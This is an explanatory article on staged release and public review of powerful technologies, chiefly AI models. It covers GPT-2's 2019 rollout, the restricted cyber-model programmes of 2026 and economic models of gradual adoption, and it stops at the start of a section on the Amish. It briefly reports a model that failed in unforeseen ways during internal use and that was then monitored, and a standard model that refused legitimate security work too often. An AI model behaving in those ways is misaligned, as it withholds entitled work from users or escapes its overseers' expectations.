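# Staged release and public review of powerful new technologies

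## What staged release and public review mean

Staged release means making a technology available in steps, giving access to more people or to more capable versions over time. In public review, people outside the organisation that developed a technology examine it and have some power to approve it, refuse it or change its use. Medicine combines the two. A drug company tests a new compound on a small group of volunteers and then on larger groups, and a regulator reviews the results and decides whether pharmacies may sell it. Most software reaches the public without a regulator's review, though companies have long tested unfinished versions on volunteers.

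Most recent cases involve artificial intelligence, particularly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then write text and computer code. In 2019 the American lab OpenAI held back the larger versions of its model GPT-2 for up to nine months. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each gave new models to selected users first, or only to them. There are roughly four views on the practice. Some people want developers to release in stages, and some want the public to decide before wide use begins. Others favour quick and wide release, so that benefits and defences spread early. A fourth group would slow development itself, because the important choices are made before release.

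### The basic terms

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer releases a model when it makes all or part of it available to outsiders.

A system may first go through a restricted stage, in which only chosen users have access. General availability begins when anyone who pays or signs up can use it. A model has open weights if people can download its weights. Copies then sit on machines the developer does not control, and nobody can recall them.

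Developers also use their own models before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, which is called internal deployment. For example, Google said at the launch of its Gemini 4 Argon model that the model was already doing a large part of the company's internal engineering work, according to the news site El Balad. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. A restricted stage prolongs this gap while giving a few outsiders access to the more capable models.

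Testing by an independent body is outside evaluation, but it counts as public review only if that body has a say over what happens next. Much of what AI developers describe as external testing does not meet this condition, because the testers only report their findings and the developer makes the decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes something in between, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access but could not veto the release. The board is meant partly to protect the testers. An auditor who gets early access from the developer has a reason to go easy on the developer's product, and a board would remove that reason.

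### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out the options as a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher was one.
- Gradual or staged. The developer opens the system in steps over a set period.
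- Hosted. The model runs on the developer's servers and people reach it through a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT.
- Cloud or API access. Programmers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Some interfaces also let them fine-tune it, which means training it further on material of their choice.
- Downloadable. Users can fetch the weights, while the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
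- Fully open. Everything is there to download, data and code included. BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together, is an example.

Towards the open end of the scale, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over what people do with it. Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale because it describes a change over time, while the other five categories describe levels of access at which a system can stay. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and is now downloadable.

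A second choice, independent of the first, is whether to give access to everyone or only to approved users. Solaiman points out that gating access in this way works much better for hosted systems than for downloads. A company can cancel a user's account, but it cannot stop an approved researcher from passing a downloaded file to a colleague. Gating still makes a download somewhat harder to get.

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named the hosted and gated part of the scale "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets others use it remotely, under rules it can enforce and revise. Researchers can still study the model through an API, the developer can see what they do, and a user is unlikely to obtain a modified version.

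A technology can be available without being usable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta offers for download, takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the servers. Many people who may lawfully download the model cannot run it themselves, whereas a closed model behind a free chat window can reach almost anybody. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that open licences do not make up for missing computers and expertise. A "wide" release may therefore mean wide permission or wide use, and the two can differ greatly.

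### Three aims that people often confuse

Developers who stage a release tend to give several reasons at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reports that OpenAI staged GPT-2's release to allow time to check the model for bias, prepare for abuse, and let the public get used to large language models. These aims are worth separating because a stage can achieve one and fail at another.

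Preventing misuse is the most fragile aim because it depends on would-be misusers having no other way to get the capability. A single leaked file or less cautious competitor can give them one. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to offer a hosted version first and release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts.

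The aim of learning how a system behaves is more robust, because the developer can still learn from a release after a rival copies the system. It requires enough varied users to run into faults that the developer's staff did not imagine, and a developer willing and able to change the product afterwards. The need for many users puts this aim at odds with preventing misuse. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), acknowledged that every extra partner adds to the research and also to the chance of a hack or a leak.

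Society's adjustment to a new technology depends largely on people who may never use the system while its release is restricted. For example, schools have to rewrite their exams, and banks have to change how they verify callers. These people need to know what is coming and have a way to prepare. A restricted stage under strict confidentiality gives them neither, but a frank public description of the technology might give them much of what they need, even without access.

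### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) includes samples of the model's writing that stay coherent for a page or more, and estimates that about half of all attempts on familiar topics produced reasonable text. OpenAI did not publish the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It also withheld the training data and training code, but released a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper for researchers.

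The company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but wrote that holding back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

The phrase "staged release" did not appear until May, when OpenAI released a second, larger version of GPT-2 and defined the practice as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The full timeline below comes from the 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues, except for the exact day of the last step, which comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

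| Date in 2019 | Model size (parameters) | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Updated report; a stronger detector accompanied the release |

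(OpenAI's early posts give 117, 345 and 762 million for the first three. The models are the same.)

OpenAI based each step partly on a judgement about what other people could or would do. In May it argued that releasing the second model added little danger because many groups could already train one as good. It also weighed how easily users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much people wanted the model for good purposes, and what signs of abuse had appeared.

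Between the steps, four outside institutions studied the unreleased models, though OpenAI kept the decision about release. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on statistical detection. The agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise required a partner to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partner's.

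Cornell's results influenced the decision most visibly. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times story, chose the best samples by hand and asked people whether they found them credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group did, compared with 83% for real Times articles. Hand-picking a model's samples inflates its scores, so they repeated the work with an automated pipeline and scored credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size raised the score by only 0.19, and OpenAI gave that small gain as a reason to release the full version. Worryingly, readers often noticed errors in the text but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which helps account for the small gap.

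Detecting GPT-2's output worked less well than the headline accuracy suggests. OpenAI's first simple detector, tested on unrestricted samples, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Its November detector reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI thought a platform would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99%. With a less accurate detector, most flagged posts can be human-written if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose one forum post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. Someone trying to evade detection could also lower accuracy by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon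 reviews without updating the simple detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

A restricted stage can produce usable findings. The Middlebury group, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got consistent synthetic propaganda for each. It then ran the output through an existing detector from GROVER, a model by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector missed most of the fakes but almost never mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flags in a hundred posts from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

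OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign of working code, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved did not seem to know much about machine learning. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not monitor state-backed groups, the most likely serious users.

The apparent lack of misuse could mean that withholding the best model worked, that nobody had much use for such a model yet, or that the abuse happened in private. The second explanation has some support. The 774-million-parameter model was public from August, and readers found its text nearly as credible as the full model's, yet OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November.

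By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University did publish a similar model, in part to show that it could be done. The chip company Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. By November larger language models than GPT-2 were already public, so withholding the final version would have done very little to prevent misuse. OpenAI said it had gone ahead with the last step to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model and its description were out. They also complained that they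 could rarely find out how far other groups had got with their replications, so OpenAI had to time its releases with only partial knowledge of what others had built.

Early on, some outside researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who built GROVER, made a more substantial objection. They argued that defenders needed such models to be public because their large generator was also the best detector of its own output. OpenAI replied that a released model helps attackers as well. Its own November detector, built on a different kind of model, cast some doubt on the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own text.

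The record on the three aims is mixed. OpenAI and its partners learned a good deal. Misuse did not show up, but nobody can now separate the reasons why. On adjustment, OpenAI hoped the public would get used to mistrusting what it reads "a little more", but none of the four partnerships set out to measure whether readers became warier between February and November.

### How the meaning shifted

In 2019, each new stage of a release meant a larger model file, which anyone could download and the developer could not take back. In 2026, a new stage usually means that more people get access to a single model that stays on the developer's servers. The change came with the move to hosted systems. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. It offered its image generator, DALL·E 2, first on a hosted page and then through an API seven months later. Solaiman, who studied releases from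 2018 to 2022, found that restricted access to language models had become more common after GPT-2, especially at large companies.

The newest form of staged release grants access according to who the user is. OpenAI began a programme for vetted security workers in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company was focusing less on limiting what its models would do and more on checking who was using them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, and that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

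Hosting a model makes staging easier to reverse, because the developer can close an account or tighten a filter the same day. It also lets the developer study the same system that everyone will later use, whereas OpenAI in 2019 studied small models and guessed at how the larger one would behave. The older approach has not entirely disappeared. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

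The word is also used more loosely now, to cover both a queue, in which everybody eventually gets the same thing, and permanent tiers, in which some people never do. Google's Argon is an example of both. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes how the model went on general sale in October, while a version without its guardrails against cyberattack stayed with vetted defenders in a programme called Fairwind.

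### The restricted stages of 2026

The year's first prominent case was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave it to organisations that could repair such flaws in the software they maintain. OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused legitimate security work less often than the standard version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the programme was intended for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) in May and announced another cyber model in August, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*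 covered. By then OpenAI had split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Red is for authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration testing.

Google limited the cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and faster model, to Fairwind, according to Fortune (2026). It did the same with Argon at first, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on October 13. OpenAI also released its flagship models GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to selected users first, and the US government had a part in the GPT-5.6 release. In September, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT customers access to Astra "over the coming days". The Indian Express reported the terms of access for the latest case, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

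| Model | Start of restricted stage (2026) | First users | Length, or position in early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 7 | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software | No general release planned; on October 6, after 26 weeks, Anthropic said members would move to a tiered programme |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | April 14 | Vetted security workers | Never opened to all; newer versions followed |
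| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | May 7 | Users in a limited preview | Newer versions followed |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | June 26 | Chosen users | 13 days, to July 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | By August 11 | Approved users only | About 12 weeks until all Daybreak Red customers could have it, on November 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cyber version (Google) | By September 3 | Members of Fairwind | No general release announced |
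| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3 | A limited set of organisations | A matter of days, on OpenAI's plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 30 | Trusted cyber defenders in Fairwind | 13 days, to October 13; the version without cyber guardrails remains restricted |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | November 5 | Select Daybreak Red customers | All approved Daybreak Red customers to follow "over the coming weeks" |

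The start dates are announcement dates, and some access began earlier. Many of Anthropic's partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7. Early access also sometimes extended beyond security teams. Argon's early testers included the accountancy firm Deloitte and the legal publisher LexisNexis, according to CNA.

General-purpose flagship models have had short stages, lasting 13 days each for GPT-5.6 and Argon. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Thirteen days may be enough to catch a bad fault or give defenders a small lead, but it is very little time for a school or a court to change anything. Specialised cyber models have had longer stages, and some may stay in limited release permanently.

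Nearly all the stages also address one danger, cyberattacks. Hospital administrators and teachers are not among the first users of a cyber model, so developers learn little from these stages about how their systems behave in hospitals or classrooms. The companies have mostly picked the first users themselves. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent third-party body with private and public members might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind in the medium term.

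## The case for releasing in stages

Four years after GPT-2, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made a general argument for introducing AI gradually. The document concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI expects such systems to make the whole world change faster, and it thinks people will cope better if the change is gradual. It therefore wants to release successively more powerful systems as it builds them, so that people can see for themselves what the technology does well and badly, workers and firms can adjust, and governments can write rules, all "while the stakes are relatively low".

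OpenAI also wrote that planning without practical experience is very hard because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far. A developer that kept its work in the laboratory until it had a finished AGI would get only one attempt at releasing it safely.

The steps in this argument are successive models, each more capable than the last. The argument has little bearing on whether any one model should go to a few users before everyone else, and a company could follow it fully while putting every model on general sale the day it was ready. The restricted stages of 2026 are closer to a condition in the same essay, where OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

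### The 2025 restatement

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views of how AI might progress. In the discontinuous view, AI systems solve toy problems until, at some moment, one of them can change the world. Developers can only practise for that moment, so they should treat today's models with more caution than seems necessary. OpenAI says it approached GPT-2 this way. In the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now holds this second view, writing that in the continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and calls its practice iterative deployment.

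Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote its GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history in the post, Fortune (2025) reported. He also thought the post subtly pushed OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point about the history, because the GPT-2 release, with its pauses to look for misuse, already looked a lot like iterative deployment. His worry about the burden of proof is more important. If a developer releases by default and expects to learn from the results, critics have to prove a danger before the release, when most of the evidence would come only afterwards.

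The idea that progress is continuous is also open to question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, asked what OpenAI meant by the word. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters normally call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. Progress can follow a smooth trend and still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with. In a later post, OpenAI expected "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years and called for extreme caution. A developer can learn less about the next model from the present one when the jump between them is larger.

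In 2025, OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It said it might limit a riskier system to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. OpenAI also does not treat staged release as sufficient in all circumstances. Its *Built for broad benefit* says the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed so that society's resilience can keep pace.

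Some practical evidence suggests that limited early use teaches a developer things that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment. The episode shows that a small group can find faults in a model's behaviour, but a company's own staff would find it much harder to learn how the same model affects a school system or an election.

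### Collingridge's dilemma

OpenAI was restating a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what needs changing. By the time the bad effects are obvious, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so change is slow and expensive. A city that has spread out around the car, for instance, can't easily go back to trams when residents object to the fumes.

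Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later without too much expense or difficulty, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Staged release follows that advice by giving a developer more time to find out what might need changing while it can still change course. This works only if the early stage is informative and can be undone.

Governments face much the same choice when they write rules. According to *Radical Optionality*, a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, while one that acts too late may miss its chance. Earlier transformative technologies often took decades to get from breakthrough to widespread use, but AI capabilities advance noticeably within months, so the period between too early and too late is much shorter.

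### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a stage can be worth. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case full use brings society 10 units of benefit a year, and a 10% chance of being bad, in which case full use does 40 units of harm a year. The comparison covers ten years and gives every year equal weight.

On average, full use is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 40) = 5 units a year. If the developer releases the technology to everyone and nobody can reverse the decision, the expected total is 50 units.

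Now suppose the developer first runs a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale, and the trial reveals whether the technology is good. The trial year is worth only 0.5. The developer then releases a good technology fully or withdraws a bad one, so the remaining nine years are worth 0.9 × 10 × 9 = 81, for a total of 81.5. The developer would do better still by releasing to everyone at once, if it could learn within a year whether the technology is good and then withdraw a bad one.

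| Plan | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release that nobody can undo | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Trial at 10% scale, then full release or withdrawal | 0.5 | 81 | 81.5 |
| Full release, with withdrawal after a year if bad | 5 | 81 | 86 |
| Trial at 10% scale that reveals nothing, then full release that nobody can undo | 0.5 | 45 | 45.5 |

With these numbers, staging is worthwhile only if a wide release is hard to undo. The trial gives up 4.5 units in the first year but can avoid an expected loss of 36 units from nine more years of a bad technology (0.1 × 40 × 9). Since 4.5 is an eighth of 36, the trial is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that a bad technology would be impossible to withdraw after wide release. Similarly, if a wide release is certain to be permanent, the trial is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-eight chance of revealing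 whether the technology is bad.

Those conditions are easy to meet, which is a large part of the appeal of staging. But the example assumes that the developer can end the trial cleanly and that nobody else copies and releases the technology in the meantime.

### Spreading slowly and waiting for bad news

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, replace the one-year trial with decades of watching. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They suggest that secondary schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even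 after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If none has arrived, the probability drops to about 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

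A planner who counts everybody's gains and losses would switch a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. In the numerical example, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G) ]

N and O are the sector's current output with the new and the old technology, and G and g are their yearly growth rates. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck. The sector loses all future output from the old technology and suffers damage of δN every year, but keeps the output of the new technology. The discount rate, ρ, makes future amounts count for less.

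Sectors with little to lose meet the condition first. Others follow as the probability of disaster falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output, that half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, that the old technology grows at 2% a year, and that the discount rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

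The last term of the condition explains why a better technology should spread more slowly. With a 4% discount rate, a permanent yearly loss that grows at 2.6% adds up to about 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows at 3.8% adds up to 500 times. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because nearly all the benefit lies in the far future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The very long adoption times therefore depend on severe damage and on a growth rate close to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the true values with much confidence, and ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution.

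Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax slows everyone down without correcting the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely while high-damage sectors have to wait. The cyber stages of 2026 did nearly the opposite, since the companies let in selected users from the field they were most worried about. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't include attackers and defenders, so it is little help in judging whether that was sensible.

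The argument over staging depends most on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by noting that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But under this assumption, society learns simply by waiting, and a small group of early users adds nothing to what it knows. The model therefore supports slow adoption, but not trials as a way to gather information. Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work, and note that early adoption might also increase the risk.

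### Giving workers time to move

A technology can do harm even when everyone knows it is good. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study workers who lose out when machines or imports replace them. Their model places workers on "islands", each representing a type of job or industry. A new technology does the work of some islands more cheaply, and its cost keeps falling. Wages drop on those islands and rise on the others. Displaced workers can move, but only a small share do so in any year, because finding a new job or learning a new skill takes time. In the model, everybody is better off in the long run, and the harm falls on people who are still waiting to move.

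Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to evidence on routine US jobs, such as data entry, after 1985. They estimated that only 2.7% of workers left the disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, about three-quarters of the workers are still in those jobs after ten years and more than half after twenty. The best policy in the model is a temporary tax on automation, set at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then phased out. In the quickest phase-out, the tax falls to 1% by 2020. The affected workers lose 1% to 3% of their welfare without the tax, but lose nothing or gain slightly with it.

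Colombia reduced its effective tariffs by 37.5% in the two years from 1990. According to the model, tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their initial level a decade later. The reform's actual speed would have been justified only if workers moved at a rate of about 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

These results support slower use of a technology, but not slower invention. In the two American cases, automation and Chinese imports, Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slower technological progress, even without a tax. A modest tax mainly discourages uses that were barely worth having, and the government can hand out the revenue. Slower progress, by contrast, makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue.

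The case for the tax would also disappear if governments could pay displaced workers directly, but governments have trouble identifying those workers. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that an American programme for people hurt by trade paid them less than one extra cent for every dollar of income they lost.

Beraja and Zorzi go further, with a model in which a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality, because firms automate more than is efficient. The best policy in the model raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation brings important gains even when the government provides generous social insurance.

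Neither model readily supports a restricted stage of a few weeks. A 10% tax lets a firm adopt immediately if the benefit is large enough, whereas a restricted stage shuts out nearly every firm whatever the benefit. The adjustment that Lehr and Restrepo describe also takes decades. But one of their points applies to AI. Depending on the circumstances, the best reform may leave a barrier in place for a while and lower it later, which is the same as announcing the change in advance so that people can save and start moving. An AI developer could give such notice without choosing any early users.

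### Testing first and then approving

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contains the model that most resembles a staged release. In the model, a single developer has built an AI system whose harm to society is uncertain. In the first period, the developer can sell the system to everybody or run a beta test on a limited group. In the second period, it releases the system widely or withdraws it.

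A bigger test is more likely to reveal the harm, but each extra user adds less than the one before. The model takes the test's size as a fraction of the size that would guarantee an answer, and raises that fraction to a power below one to get the chance of an answer. If the power is a half, a test at 1% of the full size has a 10% chance of giving an answer, and one at 25% has a 50% chance. When the expected harm is too large for immediate release, some testing is always better than none, because the first few users are so informative and the model leaves out any fixed cost of testing. When the expected harm is small, it is best to release to everyone without a test.

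A developer left to itself tests on too many people and releases too readily, because it suffers only a fraction of the harm and because, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, it is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their proposed remedy. The 2023 version of their paper found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best possible outcome when testing was cheap. The 2026 version drops liability in favour of testing followed by approval. Liability works if the developer and society agree on the risk, but a developer that thinks harm is almost impossible expects to pay almost nothing and releases anyway.

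Taxing the expected harm in advance has a different problem. The regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this by having the regulator control the number of users directly. The regulator sets the size of the test, looks at the results, and then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

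In the model, this policy gives the best possible result as judged by the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the developers' optimism is justified, the policy delays good products for no reason. Guerreiro and colleagues also accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the danger. In a separate paper on innovation, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after the event outperforms advance restrictions in many situations. The 2026 paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

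Guerreiro and colleagues assume, unlike the worked example, that the developer can withdraw even a full release after the first period. A test can still be the better choice, because it exposes fewer people while the harm is unknown. If the yearly harm from a bad technology in the earlier example rises from 40 to 140, full release with withdrawal after a year is worth 76, while the trial at 10% scale is worth 80.5. So when the expected harm in the first year outweighs the benefit, a small trial is better even though a wide release could be undone. If the test itself can't be undone, it has no value, and the regulator must decide whether to allow the system based on what it already knows.

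Regulators already use similar arrangements in other fields. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes, in which financial firms test products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since done something similar. For AI, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that firms would restrict their own products.

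Glasswing is only a partial match, because Anthropic had not planned a general release. The restricted stages of 2026 also mostly lacked the second half of the mechanism, a regulator that could refuse the wider release.

### When only use reveals the harm

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the risks of AI are real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) gives this view a formal basis. Gans argues that the case for delay depends on how regulators find out about harm. If they learn from real-world adoption, society should generally adopt AI faster, so that people discover the harms sooner and can react to them. The case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible.

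Several of the harms people worry about seem to be of this type. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper for general readers, mentions misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers. All are hard to assess until people use a product in the real world. Waiting would then postpone the benefits, and society would learn nothing from it.

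Suppose, in the worked example, that only full-scale use reveals whether the technology is bad. The small trial followed by permanent release is then worth 45.5, less than the 50 from releasing to everyone at the start. If the developer can withdraw a wide release after a year, immediate release is worth 86, and Gans is right by a wide margin. If the developer can't withdraw it, society discovers the harm too late to act on it, and the only choice is whether to take the gamble. Faster adoption is therefore most valuable when harms appear only in use and people can still stop using the technology once they discover those harms.

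Gans's practical advice is less sweeping than his model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) opposes a pause and calls for more small-scale experiments that could identify harms while the damage can still be limited. That is fairly close to staged release, provided the experiments include the people who would be harmed. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly over whether society learns anything by waiting.

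Small experiments reveal some harms better than others. A few hundred security specialists can probably find out whether a model writes working attack code without the public's help. One school can find out whether its pupils learn less when a chatbot helps with their homework, but not what happens to the value of a diploma when every school in the country does the same, because that effect doesn't exist at a small scale. A developer who wants to learn about that kind of harm has to release the product widely, and should first make sure they can withdraw it.

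## The case for public review before wide use

Supporters of public review argue that the people who will live with a technology should judge it before it spreads, because the developer doesn't know what they value and won't suffer all the harm if it goes wrong. They doubt that anyone knows in advance what other people will count as harm. For example, a trial can measure how long people spend on the telephone each day, but the people themselves have to say whether that is too long. Economists such as Acemoglu and Lensman instead imagine a planner who already knows what counts as harm and only has to find out whether it is coming.

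One argument for public review is that reviewers may catch harms that the developer missed or had no reason to care about. Another is based on consent, and it would hold even if the developer's forecasts were perfect. On this view, a community is entitled to refuse a technology that would have benefited it.

Communities have reviewed telephones, food, police cameras and mosquitoes before their wide use. Some reviewers could refuse the technology, while others could only give advice.

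### Old Order Amish districts

The Amish are a Christian group in rural North America who travel by horse and buggy and keep apart from the wider society. They do not reject technology as such. Each church has an *Ordnung*, a code of conduct that members promise to follow for life, and it can expel and shun those who break the promise. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) explains that leaders and members discuss a new issue and add to the code when they reach a consensus.

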